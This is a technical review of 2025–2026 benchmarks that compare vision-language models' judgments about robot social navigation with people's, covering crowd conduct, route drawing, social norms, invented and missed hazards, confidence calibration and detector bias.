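No sensor measures whether a robot should have waited for someone at a doorway, so researchers compare models' answers with people's. The participants who rated VLM-Social-Nav's robot were rating its planner as well as its model. Asking models and people the same question about the same scene tests the model's judgment more directly. Three benchmarks from 2025 do this, one for crowds, one for routes and one for social norms.

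Agreement with people is an imperfect measure of a model's reliability. A photograph can mislead people as well as models, and people often disagree about what conduct is appropriate. The meaning of a benchmark's scores depends a good deal on how the benchmark handles that disagreement.

### Sixty crowded scenes

Munje, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SocialNav-SUB*, chose 60 difficult campus scenes from SCAND's recordings of human-steered robots, favouring large crowds, people close to the robot and robots that moved a lot from side to side. An average scene has between six and seven pedestrians and consists of ten images covering 2.5 seconds. Tracking software put a numbered circle on each pedestrian and plotted everyone's estimated position on a second, overhead view. Models and people received the same images.

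Twelve of the 15 questions are about each of the 399 numbered pedestrians in the scenes, and the other three are about the robot or its goal, for a total of 4,968 questions. Some are about where a person is, and others are about how the person or the robot moves. The rest are about conduct, such as whether the robot is avoiding, overtaking, following, yielding to or not considering person 2, and which of these it should do next. A total of 153 people in the United States answered online, with at least five people for each scene.

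Munje and colleagues used two measures. Probability of agreement (PA) is the share of people who gave the same answer as the model, averaged over all questions. The consensus-weighted version (CWPA) compares the number of people who agree with the model to the number who gave the most common answer. If $n$ people answer each of $N$ questions, $a_q$ of them agree with the model on question $q$, and $m_q$ of them gave the most common answer, then

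$$\text{PA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_q \frac{a_q}{n}, \qquad \text{CWPA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_q \frac{a_q}{m_q}$$

Suppose five people say what the robot should do about person 2. Three say "avoid", one says "yield to" and one says "not consider". A model that answers "avoid" scores 3/5 = 0.6 on the first measure and 3/3 = 1 on the second. "Yield to" scores 0.2 and 0.33, and "follow" scores zero on both. On another question, all five people say "not consider", so that answer scores 1 on both measures and any other answer scores zero. A model that gives the most common answer to both questions averages 0.8 on the first measure, the highest possible average. Over the whole benchmark, the highest possible average is 0.74.

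The table gives the first measure, from September 2025, and the percentage of answers that no participant gave.

| Source of answers | All questions | Position | Movement | Conduct | Answers nobody gave (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common human answer | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.76 | – |
| Hand-written rules | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.71 | – |
| o4-mini | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 6.4 |
| Average person | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.62 | – |
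| Gemini 2.0 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 15.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 9.0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 23.6 |
| LLaVa-Next-Video | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 33.8 |

### Below the rules, level with a person

The best model, o4-mini, scored slightly lower than a set of hand-written rules and slightly higher than the average participant. Both are true because the average participant is easy to beat. In the example with five people, each of the three who said "avoid" agrees with two of the other four, and the remaining two agree with nobody. The average participant therefore scores 0.3, half the score of the most common answer, even if all five looked carefully. A system that reliably gives the most common answer will beat the average participant without understanding the scene better than anyone in the group.

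In rough outline, the rules use the tracked positions to draw one line from the robot to its goal and another along the pedestrian's path. If the lines cross, the output is "avoid"; otherwise, it is "not consider". The rules can never output "yield", yet their outputs matched people's judgments about conduct more often than any VLM's did. Most of the numbered pedestrians were probably bystanders, for whom "not consider" is the usual answer.

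The rules also have an advantage because they are given everyone's position, while the VLMs must work it out from a picture. But a robot with a lidar and a tracker has those positions too, so an engineer deciding whether to add a VLM should still want it to beat the rules.

Some of the questions are easy to score well on because so many of the people are bystanders. LLaVa-Next-Video scored 0.79, the same as the rules, when asked whether a given person should affect the robot's next movement, but only 0.08 when asked what the robot should do about that person. It probably answered "no" to nearly every question about whether a person mattered, then recommended an action anyway. A planner that used the second answer would steer around people who were far from its path.

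### Answers that nobody gave

An answer that one person in five shares may be a reasonable minority view, but an answer that nobody shares is more worrying, and o4-mini gave one to 6.4 percent of the questions. Some of these answers may not be wrong, because even if one person in ten would choose an answer, there is a 59 percent chance that nobody in a group of five will choose it. That is true for every model, though, so it doesn't explain why LLaVa-Next-Video's rate was five times as high.

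How often o4-mini was wrong depended on the answer it gave. When it answered that the robot was yielding to somebody, no participant agreed in 57 percent of cases. When it answered that the robot was not considering a person, no participant agreed in only 2.7 percent of cases, but it gave this answer 84 percent of the time. Together, these rates mean that for about 2 percent of pedestrians, or roughly one pedestrian in every seven scenes, o4-mini saw no response where every participant saw one. Overlooking a person in this way is probably worse than imagining that the robot is yielding to one, but the average score of 0.62 does not distinguish between these errors.

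o4-mini dates from April 2025, and newer models may well do better. The scores for the rules and the most common answer stay the same whatever model takes the test, so a new model has only 0.10 to gain between matching the rules and reaching the ceiling.

### Better positions, better judgments

Models might misjudge conduct because they have misread where people are. To test this, Munje and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 the most common human answers about position and movement before asking it about conduct. Its agreement with people rose on all seven conduct questions. It rose from 0.64 to 0.78 on whether a person was affecting the robot's movement, and from 0.51 to 0.60 on what the robot was doing about the person. One of the supplied answers stated whether the person was in the robot's way, which almost answers the first of these questions. Agreement still rose, but by less, in a further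 experiment that accounted for this.

Even with this help, Gemini 2.0 performed only about as well as the rules. The result still supports giving a VLM measured positions, as G2-Nav does by sending a list of tracked objects, instead of making the VLM estimate them.

In another experiment, which came closer to driving, the models picked the robot's next position from several options. The table shows how often they picked the position the human driver had reached, as a percentage averaged over five runs.

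| Information about the scene | o4-mini | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.1 | 37.2 | 34.4 |
| Random answers | 30.9 | 34.7 | 32.3 |
| The model's own answers | 39.0 | 41.1 | 37.2 |
| Most common human answers | 46.3 | 46.7 | 42.1 |

Accurate information about the scene helped every model, but none matched the driver even half the time. Some of the positions the models chose instead may have been just as polite, so the mismatches are not necessarily all mistakes.

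### Drawing a route on a photograph

In *NaviTrace*, Windecker, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked models for a whole route. Each of the 1,000 photographs comes with an instruction, such as "Go to the red car", and the model must draw the route for a walker, a legged robot, a wheeled delivery robot or a cyclist. Experts drew more than 3,000 routes by hand, including several for the same traveller when they were equally good. The researchers keep the routes for half the photographs secret so that developers can't train on them.

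The error of a drawn route $T$ is

$$E(T) = \min_{T'}\big[\text{DTW}(T,T') + \text{FDE}(T,T')\big] + \text{Penalty}(T)$$

where $T'$ is one of the experts' routes for that traveller. The first term, dynamic time warping, pairs up the points of the two routes in order, letting either route wait for the other, and adds up the distances between the pairs. The second is the distance between the two end points. For the penalty, a segmentation model labels each pixel, and the software averages hand-set values for the surfaces along the route. A road may have a higher value for a walker than for a cyclist.

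A straight vertical line up the middle of the image has an average error of 3,234.75, and the final score uses this as its zero:

$$\text{Score} = 100 \times \frac{3234.75 - E(T)}{3234.75}$$

A perfect copy of an expert's route scores 100. A route with a warping distance of 1,200, an end-point error of 250 and a penalty of 167 has a total error of 1,617 and scores 50. A route worse than the vertical line gets a negative score.

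The formula's ranking of routes had a correlation with people's ranking of 0.842 using the warping distance alone, 0.866 with the end point added, and 0.871 with the penalty also added. The penalty adds very little. It is averaged over the route, so a short stretch across a dangerous surface barely changes a long route's score, even if that stretch is the only part that matters for safety.

The results below, from October 2025, separate finding the goal from choosing a way to it.

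| Route | Score |
|---|---|
| Straight line to the goal that Gemini 2.5 Pro picked | 29.65 |
| Whole route by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.38 |
| Straight line to the correct goal | 51.89 |
| Route by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was told the correct goal | 56.55 |
| Route by people | 75.40 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of eight models, but it scored 41 points less than people and 17.5 less than a straight line to the correct goal. Its main weakness was finding the goal in the image. Another model, o3, often had a grounding failure in which it described the correct route in words but drew a different one. Many of the planners in earlier sections already have the goal's coordinates, so the last three rows matter more for them. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was given the goal, its routes scored less than 5 points more than a straight line and 19 points less than those of people, who weren't told the goal.

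Windecker and colleagues found only minor differences between travellers and between kinds of scene. A later breakdown in *CrossTracer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows larger differences. In NaviTrace, "social norms" means following rules and signs, for example by using a crosswalk or staying off the grass, and "semantic terrain" means recognising what a surface is and how it will behave.

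| Model | Overall | Semantic terrain | Social norms | Legged robot | Wheeled robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.7 | 36.0 | 22.9 | 36.5 | 31.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 26.2 | 25.2 | 15.5 | 28.4 | 24.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.4 | 0.0 | −1.9 | 7.1 | 7.1 |

All three models did worse on social norms than overall. Reaching a crosswalk off to one side requires a bent route, so straight lines may simply score worse in these scenes, but a robot would have to plan that bend too. Most of the photographs come from Switzerland. Each shows a single moment, so the benchmark doesn't test how a robot should respond to people as they move.

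### Choosing the proper thing to do

*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,853 questions about 1,077 first-person video clips, in which the person holding the camera isn't necessarily going anywhere. In one clip, a hiking companion is stuck in mud, and the wish to help conflicts with the need to stay safe. The model chooses the most appropriate of five actions and then the best of five reasons for it. It also marks every action that would be sensible.

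People chose both the right action and the right reason 92.4 percent of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did so 53.7 percent of the time, compared with 50.0 percent for o4-mini and 39.8 percent for GPT-4o. Always choosing the same option would have scored 25.3 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 22.1 percent when given the questions without the video. These results also date from 2025.

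The gap of almost 39 points is large partly because of how the researchers chose the questions. Two people had to confirm each answer, and the researchers settled any disagreements, so the questions are mostly ones that people agree on. Software also removed questions that language models could answer without the video. SocialNav-SUB keeps the cases where people disagree, which is why the most common answer scores only 0.74 there. The human scores of 92.4 percent and 0.74 therefore don't mean that people understand norms better than they understand crowds.

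Rezaei and colleagues also read the models' reasoning on 100 questions. More than 70 percent of the errors came from misjudging which actions were acceptable or which norm should take priority, and fewer than 25 percent came from misreading the video. Perception seems to matter more in SocialNav-SUB, where correct positions improved the answers, because a crowd of numbered pedestrians is hard to read and the right action often depends on who is in the way. It is easy to see that the hiker is stuck. A robot will meet both kinds of problem, so better tracking alone won't be enough.

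### Training on positions and conduct

One easy remedy is to put examples in the prompt. When Rezaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o the five EgoNormia examples most relevant to each new clip, its score rose from 39.8 to 49.2 percent, while random examples raised it only to 41.3 percent. On 11 questions about video from a robot, the relevant examples raised GPT-4o's score from 1 correct answer to 5, compared with 8 for people. That is too few questions to give a reliable result.

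A more common response to the poor results is that general-purpose models were trained on few images of crowds from a robot's viewpoint and need more. In *AutoSpatial*, Kong, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA on recordings in which the pedestrians' positions were already known. Simple rules described each pedestrian by one of five directions, five distance bands and eight headings, such as "slightly to the right", "very close" and moving west. This produced thousands of questions and answers without human effort. For 72 harder scenes, people also wrote what was happening, what the robot should do and why.

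The team then tested the model on positions and headings in held-out images. For a separate image set, SNEI, three other models rated its proposed actions from 1 to 10. The table, from March 2025, gives the average of the three ratings.

| Training | Positions and headings (0 to 1) | Proposed action (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.376 | 5.5 |
| 72 human descriptions | 0.404 | 5.7 |
| Automatic labels | 0.680 | 5.8 |
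| Both | 0.710 | 6.7 |

The automatic labels taught the model where people were, but on their own they hardly improved its choice of action. It also needed the human descriptions, though halving their number to 36 lowered the action rating by only 0.1. Models judged these results, but people also ranked the fully trained version first for its actions. When seven people ranked three versions on 49 scenes, its average rank was 1.43, compared with 2.03 for the version trained on descriptions alone and 2.55 for the untrained one.

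In *SocialNav-MoE*, Kawabata, Zhang and Xiao (2025) aimed to build a model small enough to run quickly. Their model has 5.74 billion parameters and gives 1.7 answers per second, compared with 0.21 for GPT-4o and 0.09 for Claude. They trained it on 265 SNEI images and tested it on 60 others by measuring how closely its wording matched a human-written action. In December 2025, it scored 0.551 on one such measure, compared with 0.376 for GPT-4o and 0.417 for Claude.

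The speed is useful, but the other scores compare wording and so are little help in judging conduct. "Pass the group on the left" and "pass the group on the right" differ by only one word, though they are opposite instructions. The small model had also learned the style of the reference answers, and part of its training rewarded it for similar wording. GPT-4o and Claude had no such training, so they could have proposed the same action in different words and scored lower.

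Wang and colleagues gave CrossTracer a better test by evaluating it on NaviTrace. One model draws a route without knowing which robot will follow it, and a small network called an adapter then shifts the points to suit the robot. In August 2026, the system scored 45.7, compared with 35.7 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without the adapter, it scored 22.6. The adapter made the largest difference in scenes about accessibility, such as those with wheelchair ramps, and in scenes about social norms, where it raised the score from 1.3 to 37.9.

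The adapter learned those norms from routes generated by software, not from people's judgments. To make the 62,000 training examples, the software segmented each image, gave each kind of surface a cost for each robot from a list the researchers had written, and searched for the lowest-cost path. NaviTrace's penalty uses the same kind of segmentation model and hand-set values, so part of the improvement may come from that similarity.

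CrossTracer still scored lower than a straight line to the correct goal, which scored 51.9. When the goal was marked on the image, CrossTracer's score rose to 63.9, about 7 points above Gemini 2.5 Pro with similar help and 11.5 points below people who did not have the goal marked.

### What newer models have shown

The OWN 2026 Workshop's *NaviTrace Leaderboard* (2026) invited new entries between 13 May and 3 July 2026. CrossTracer's comparison came out after that, but the strongest general-purpose model it included was Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025. The comparison therefore doesn't show how far 2026 models have narrowed the gap with people.

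In *WayTrace* (November 2026), Patel, Frey and colleagues trained a model on 1.19 million examples to draw the route for a short command such as "Take the left fork". The model scored 83.2 on NaviTrace's formula. People scored 75.4 in 2025, but on a different test, so the scores don't show that the model outperforms people. WayTrace's test has 953 hand-drawn routes on 332 street images, its commands cover one manoeuvre at a time, and no people took it. The training data also included the public half of NaviTrace. Other navigation systems scored at most 57.0 on WayTrace's test, so the training clearly helped.

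WayTrace also measured a robot's behavior, which is better evidence about social rules than the shape of a drawn line. In a simulated copy of Zurich's old town, the robot crossed the road outside the zebra crossing in fewer than 6 percent of crossings. CityWalker and VAMOS, which followed map coordinates and used the same low-level controller, did so in 55 and 32 percent, even with perfect positioning.

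A separate general-purpose VLM chooses the WayTrace robot's next command. Patel and colleagues replayed 957 of these decisions to several 2026 models and counted critical errors, those that would have ended the trip, such as turning the wrong way or leaving a crossing early. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash each made critical errors in 3.2 percent of decisions. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which the team used because it answers three to five times faster, made them in 5.1 percent.

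Those rates can't apply to every moment of a drive. The robot requests a decision every 2 seconds, so an average trip needs about 200. At a rate of 5.1 percent, hardly any trips would succeed, but 83 percent did. The replayed decisions probably include a higher share of difficult moments than a typical drive, and simple checks on the robot also reject commands that come far too early.

The 3.2 percent figure is the only one here for the strongest 2026 models, and it doesn't measure agreement with people. The test's correct answers came from the planned route and the robot's true position, so it covers when to turn or cross, but not whether to wait for someone already crossing.

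## Invented obstacles and overlooked hazards

A model can introduce two kinds of error into a cost map: hallucinated constraints, which are obstacles, rules or off-limits areas that don't exist, and missed constraints, which are real ones the model leaves out. In the park, an invented fence across the direct route sends the robot on the long detour unnecessarily, or leaves it stuck if the fence is a hard exclusion and the detour is blocked. An overlooked sign can send the robot across a private lawn, and an overlooked drain can trap a wheel. A wheel could get trapped this way with BehAV, whose map gives an unlisted drain about the same cost as pavement.

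Range sensors can detect some of the hazards a model misses. *What the Elevation Map Cannot See* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares a photograph of a floor with a height map of the same place. In the height map, a box stands out clearly, a bottle is hard to tell from noise, and a phone and a water spill don't show up at all. For flat hazards like these, the robot may have to rely on the model alone. Lidar also can't show that the model has invented a spill, because its readings would be much the same if the spill were real.

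GPT-4o both missed and invented hazards in one small test, reported in *Autonomous VR-Based Risk Detection for Situational Awareness in Dangerous Settings* (2026). It found 18 of 19 hazards, missing a gas cylinder hidden behind another object. It also raised four false alarms. Two were real hazards with the wrong label, and the other two were hazards that did not exist, including a container of flammable liquid. All the errors occurred in scenes where objects stood close together.

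### Forty-five interiors and five travellers

*CapNav* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell which routes through a building suit a given traveller. It used 3D scans of 45 real interiors and 473 tasks, such as going from a sofa to a desk in another room. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the tasks, and the researchers checked them by hand. Asking about each task for five travellers gave 2,365 questions.

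Annotators established the right answers by steering a block of the traveller's size through the scan and checking whether it could pass and turn. They marked each connection between neighbouring places as passable or not, and gave a reason if it wasn't. Of the 5,075 labels, 1,130 were "not passable". A task is possible if at least one route uses only passable connections, and a model can propose any such route.

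The model receives a video tour averaging 160 seconds, a list of about 14 named places, and the traveller's size and abilities. It isn't told how the places connect. It must answer yes and give a route, or answer no and explain what blocks the way. The overall score averages four parts: whether the yes or no is right, whether the route exists, how much of it the traveller can pass, and whether the reason for a "no" matches the annotators'. An LLM judges the reasons, and agreed with people on 89 percent of a sample of 300.

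Su and colleagues tested 13 models in November 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, and the table gives its score for each traveller.

| Traveller | Main limits | Possible tasks (%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult with no motor disability | None | 100 | 86.0 |
| Four-legged robot | Can't operate doors or lifts | 97 | 61.2 |
| Sweeping robot | Needs a flat floor | 57 | 70.9 |
| Wheelchair user | No stairs, needs room to turn | 48 | 65.5 |
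| Humanoid robot | No stairs, needs a 0.9-metre gap | 22 | 54.5 |

The four-legged robot can complete almost every task that the adult can, so real obstacles can explain little of the 25-point drop in score from the adult to the robot. Invented closed doors, which this robot can't open, are a plausible cause, but the paper doesn't break down errors by traveller.

### What the overall score hides

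Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 67.2 overall, while people averaged 60.6. This is weak evidence that the model beats people, because only four people took the test, with 20 tasks each, and their scores ranged from 49 to 74.8.

On the four parts of the score, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 84.3 for its yes and no answers, 73.0 for routes that exist, 79.2 for passable connections, but only 32.3 for its reasons. The judge therefore rejected the reasons for about two-thirds of its "no" answers. A model that invents a closed door on a route blocked by stairs gets credit for the "no", but inventing obstacles will also make it reject passable routes elsewhere. About 65 percent of the tasks are possible, so a program that always answered yes would score about 79 on the yes and no part if all the answers are pooled, not far below Gemini's 84.3.

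Su and colleagues also inspected 1,500 outputs, drawn from ten combinations of model and settings, by drawing the results in the 3D scans.

| Error | Outputs |
|---|---|
| The route links places that don't connect, or has the wrong start or end | 659 |
| The model reports an obstacle that doesn't exist | 418 |
| The model ignores a gap or turning space that is too tight | 191 |
| The answer contradicts the traveller's stated abilities | 10 |

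The impossible connections are the most common error but probably the least worrying for the robots described here, because their planners search a measured map, which has no opening where there is a wall. Invented obstacles are harder to catch, since many of these systems let a model add cost anywhere.

The models appear to overlook tight spaces at a higher rate than they invent obstacles, even though the table shows about twice as many invented obstacles. A model can invent an obstacle in any building, but it can overlook a tight space only where there is one. At most 466 of the benchmark's 2,365 questions involve a narrow passage or a lack of turning space. If the 1,500 outputs had the same mix, about 295 of them involved one of these problems, and the models ignored it in 191. By this estimate, they overlooked tight spaces roughly two-thirds of the time, while they invented obstacles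 in 28 percent of all outputs.

### Why stairs are easier than gaps

All the models did much better on stairs and door sills than on narrow passages and turning spaces. Stairs look distinctive at any size, and a model that recognises them only has to check whether the traveller can climb. For a gap, it has to estimate the width and compare it with the traveller's.

A single image doesn't determine a doorway's width. With a focal length of 500 pixels, a doorway 0.84 metres wide at a distance of 3 metres and one 1.12 metres wide at 4 metres both span 140 pixels. The humanoid robot is 0.9 metres wide and fits through only the wider one. The model has to estimate the distance from other cues, such as the size of the furniture, and a modest error in that estimate reverses its answer about whether the robot fits.

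A robot with a lidar can measure the width of a gap, and an ordinary cost map already marks cells where the robot's body would touch an obstacle. It therefore makes sense to use the sensors for widths and the model only for identifying objects. But the sensors can't measure a doorway that is out of range, so a model that plans a whole route in advance may still send the robot to a gap it can't fit through.

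Scores generally rose as Su and colleagues increased the number of video frames from 16 to 32, 64 or one per second, with the largest gains in the stronger models. In some models, however, the extra frames led to more invented obstacles, because the model treated something conspicuous but harmless as a barrier. Su and colleagues observed this by reading outputs and give no count. Such an increase makes sense statistically. If each frame independently had a 1 percent chance of prompting a false obstacle, the chance of at least one would be 15 percent with 16 frames and 81 percent with 163, the average for a full video. Real frames overlap and models read them together, so the true increase should be smaller.

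Letting the models reason at length before answering raised scores by an average of 6.9 points but increased the average response time from 15 to 124 seconds. That delay may be acceptable for planning a route before setting off, but not for reacting to a door ahead.

The team also expanded the benchmark to about 13,000 tasks and fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on them, which raised its score from 45.3 to 55.2. The model took dimensions into account more, but it also frequently classified passable narrow gaps as blocked, and its score for reasons fell from 0.30 to 0.25. It seems to have learned that narrow passages are often a problem without learning to measure them. An engineer who looked only at the ten-point gain could deploy a more cautious robot without noticing.

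### Danger by association

A model can raise a false alarm without misreading the picture. Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, made 355 pairs of construction scenes that differed only in whether a worker stood near an excavator or safely away from it. Zhou asked two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B, whether each scene was hazardous.

The models' internal scores distinguished near scenes from far ones quite well, with AUROCs of 0.82 and 0.91 (0.5 is chance). The near scene got the higher hazard score in 79 and 73 percent of pairs. Yet the models labeled 74 and 100 percent of the far scenes hazardous. When Zhou removed the worker from the picture, Qwen's rate fell to 11 percent. The worker's presence affected Qwen's score 2.4 times as much as the worker's position did, and InternVL's score 3.2 times as much.

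For example, suppose an excavator alone scores −1 and the model raises an alarm above 0. A distant worker adds 2.4, for a score of 1.4, and moving the worker close adds another 1, for 2.4. The model correctly scores the scene with the close worker higher, but it raises an alarm for both, and the alarm for the distant worker is false. Raising the threshold to 1.9 would separate these two scenes, but real scores vary from scene to scene. Zhou got a better result by making Qwen's decision depend on its internal signal for near and far. This raised the share of safe scenes it correctly passed from 0.36 to 0.58, at the same rate of detected hazards.

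These results came from construction images and fairly small models, but a robot that asks a VLM to look for hazards could easily have the same problem with a child near a road or a trolley near a staircase. *Don't Fool Me Twice* (2026) makes a similar criticism of *Language as Cost*, which asks GPT-4o to list possible dangers. It argues that listing every potential hazard makes robots too cautious and often forces detours around things that look dangerous but pose no threat to that particular robot. If the model neglects position, the software could ask it which pairs of objects are dangerous together, then raise the cost only when the measured distance between them is short.

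### Thin grass, wet ground and low kerbs

Outdoors, much of the trouble comes from ground that is neither clearly good nor clearly bad. Zeng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *TARIC*, describe a system that guides robots to distant landmarks, using Qwen3-VL to score ten directions in the camera's view for traversability. If recent scores for a direction have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the robot may go that way only if

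$$\mu - \lambda\sigma \ge \tau$$

The team set λ to 1. The threshold τ is 0.7 for a wheeled Scout Mini and 0.5 for a legged Go1, which can walk over low grass and small bumps. Suppose the scores for a strip of thin grass alternate between 0.9 and 0.6. Their mean is 0.75 and their standard deviation is 0.15, so the left side is 0.75 − 0.15 = 0.60. The legged robot may cross, but the wheeled one may not, even though the mean is above its threshold. Treating inconsistent scores as a sign of danger is sensible for safety, but it means that noise in the scores can stop a robot from crossing.

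Zeng and colleagues report that the scores were reliable on ground that was clearly open or clearly blocked. They were less reliable where thin grass partly covered pavement, on shaded or wet surfaces, and at low kerbs seen from a shallow angle. The robot then made an unnecessary detour in a direction that looked safer. This happened most often with the Scout Mini, whose stricter threshold excluded ground it could have crossed. Each detour was minor, but it lengthened the stretches when the robot couldn't see its goal. The robot's stored estimate of the goal's position could drift over 50 metres or more without a sighting. At a junction with several exits, an error of a few degrees was enough to send it down the wrong path.

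The paper doesn't count the detours. On two campus routes of 600 to 1,000 metres, the Scout Mini reached its goal in 16 of 40 runs, compared with 7 for the best rival. The terrain check seems worth having despite its false alarms, because removing it in simulation lowered the success rate from 41 to 36 percent and a measure that also rewards short routes from 0.35 to 0.22.

The model also missed hazards because it updated its scores only every 2 to 3 seconds. People sometimes stepped in front of the robot between updates, so an operator had to take over. A stricter terrain threshold would have lengthened the detours without preventing these failures.

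### Whether confidence gives the errors away

If a model were less confident when it was wrong, software could lower the cost of obstacles reported with low confidence and check more closely any ground reported clear with low confidence. Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026) tested this most directly in *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*. They gave three open models 34,912 frames from recorded drives and asked whether each situation was safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. The correct labels came from measured distances and contact sensors. They took confidence from the probabilities the models assigned to the three labels, rather than asking the models to state it.

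With images only, the correlation between confidence and correctness was about 0.3 for Qwen2.5-VL, which is useful but weak. For InternVL it was close to zero or slightly negative with up to 24 images, and about −0.5 with 26 or more, meaning that confidence tended to be higher for wrong answers. Adding lidar and motion data to those longer sequences raised the correlation to about 0.1. A rule such as "trust answers above 90 percent" could therefore help with one model and do harm with another, or stop working when the input changes.

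The models also almost never used the most important label, "unsafe." None of the 96 combinations of model, input and number of images identified more than 1.06 percent of the unsafe frames, or about 15 of 1,419. Qwen's accuracy of 72 to 73 percent with images only obscures this, because always answering "safe" would have been right 71.6 percent of the time.

Farooq and colleagues found that a "potentially unsafe" answer usually came before an unsafe event. In each of the 24 set-ups they examined for this, the model gave no advance warning of between 2 and 22 of the 86 events. But a model that warned all the time would also miss very few, and most of the warnings came too early to be useful. Even the best set-up gave a well-timed warning for only 19 events.

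Asking the model to state its confidence in words may be no better. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) varied the reasoning that accompanied a model's answers, and in roughly 64 to 73 percent of cases the model's stated confidence in what it had seen hardly changed. Training meant to make the confidence more accurate raised that share to between 70 and 79 percent. The paper didn't test navigation, but stated confidence that barely depends on the reasoning is a poor basis for opening or closing a path.

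Another idea is to ask the same question several times and distrust answers that vary. *CPNav* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a robot searching for objects in simulated homes, where GPT-5 nano scored each possible movement. The success rate was 74.0 percent when the list of acceptable movements was built from repeated answers, 76.7 percent when it was built from a single answer, and 81.0 percent when the robot took the highest-scoring movement. These differences are small for 200 trips, but repetition used about nine times as much text as a single answer and brought no visible benefit.

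Checking the scores against results worked better. The team ran 500 practice trips and recorded the lowest score on the best successful route of each. They then set a cut-off low enough to keep an entire good route on at least 70 percent of similar trips. The cut-off was 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, so movements with very low scores had often been right. Discarding only movements that scored below the cut-off raised success to 86.0 percent in simulation, and from 16 to 20 of 24 trials on a real robot.

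Darabi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *GroundControl*, ranked 300 simulated trips by how likely each was to fail. A ranking's score is the average failure rate as trips are added from the most to the least trusted, so lower is better. For GPT-4o, a random ranking scored 0.48, ranking by the variety of the robot's movements scored 0.38, and ranking by the agreement between its successive plans scored 0.37. Shifting plans are therefore a modest warning sign. Ranking by progress towards the goal scored 0.20, close to the best possible, but it used the true distance to the goal up to the end of the trip, which nearly reveals whether the trip succeeded.

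None of these studies tests whether a model's confidence separates real obstacles from invented ones on a cost map. Until one does, an engineer can treat that confidence as a raw score and use local records to check how often obstacles with that score are real.

### How sure is sure enough

That measured frequency, *q*, is what the decision to block an area needs. As before, *H* is the harm of an accident in cells of driving, so crossing costs *qH* on average. If the detour adds *D* cells, the robot should go round when

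$$q > \frac{D}{H}$$

In the park, *D* is 20. If the accident would be a scraped wheel, which is as bad as driving 200 cells, the threshold is 10 percent.

Suppose that 2 percent of places like this contain a real hazard, and that the model flags 90 percent of the real hazards and 28 percent of the harmless places. These rates are invented. The chance that a flagged place is really hazardous is

$$q = \frac{0.02 \times 0.90}{0.02 \times 0.90 + 0.98 \times 0.28} \approx 0.062$$

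The model finds nearly every hazard, but about 94 percent of its alarms are false because harmless places are so much more common. A place it doesn't flag has a 0.28 percent chance of being hazardous. The right decision then depends on how much harm a hazard would do.

| Harm of an accident (cells) | Go round if *q* exceeds | Flagged place (6.2%) | Unflagged place (0.28%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10% | Cross | Cross |
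| 2,000 | 1% | Go round | Cross |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Go round | Go round |

In the last row, the robot should go around even when the model reports no hazard. When the risk is as serious as a fall down a staircase, a model that misses one hazard in ten isn't enough to establish that the path is safe, and the robot also needs a sensor that detects the drop.

The threshold also rises with the length of the detour. With a harm of 2,000 cells, it is 1 percent for a detour of 20 extra cells but 10 percent for one of 200, so with the longer detour the robot should cross the flagged place. A soft cost of *qH* makes this adjustment automatically, but a hard exclusion doesn't. Many of NavPatch's false map changes did no harm because they were away from the route and required no detour.

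Often the robot can do better than either crossing or going round by first taking another look. Suppose that driving 3 extra cells gives it a view that settles whether the hazard is real. It then makes the 20-cell detour only 6.2 percent of the time, so it drives an average of 3 + 0.062 × 20, or about 4.2, extra cells. Going round every time adds 20 cells, and crossing carries an expected harm equivalent to 12.4 cells even when the harm itself is equivalent to only 200. The new view has to come from a different position, though, or the model may repeat its mistake, as Spot's did.

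## Unequal treatment of people and differences between cultures

A benchmark that reports only an average error rate doesn't show how the errors are distributed among people. A robot that fails to give way in 5 percent of encounters may fail everyone equally often, or it may fail only wheelchair users, in half of its encounters with them, if they make up a tenth of all encounters.

### How bias reaches a social cost

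A robot can be considerate only towards people it has detected. In VLM-Social-Nav, the social cost stays at zero until the object detector finds somebody. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) cites audits in which person detectors missed children, women and people with darker skin more often than others. The lidar would still register a missed person as an obstacle, so the robot would probably go round them, but it would show them no more courtesy than any other obstacle.

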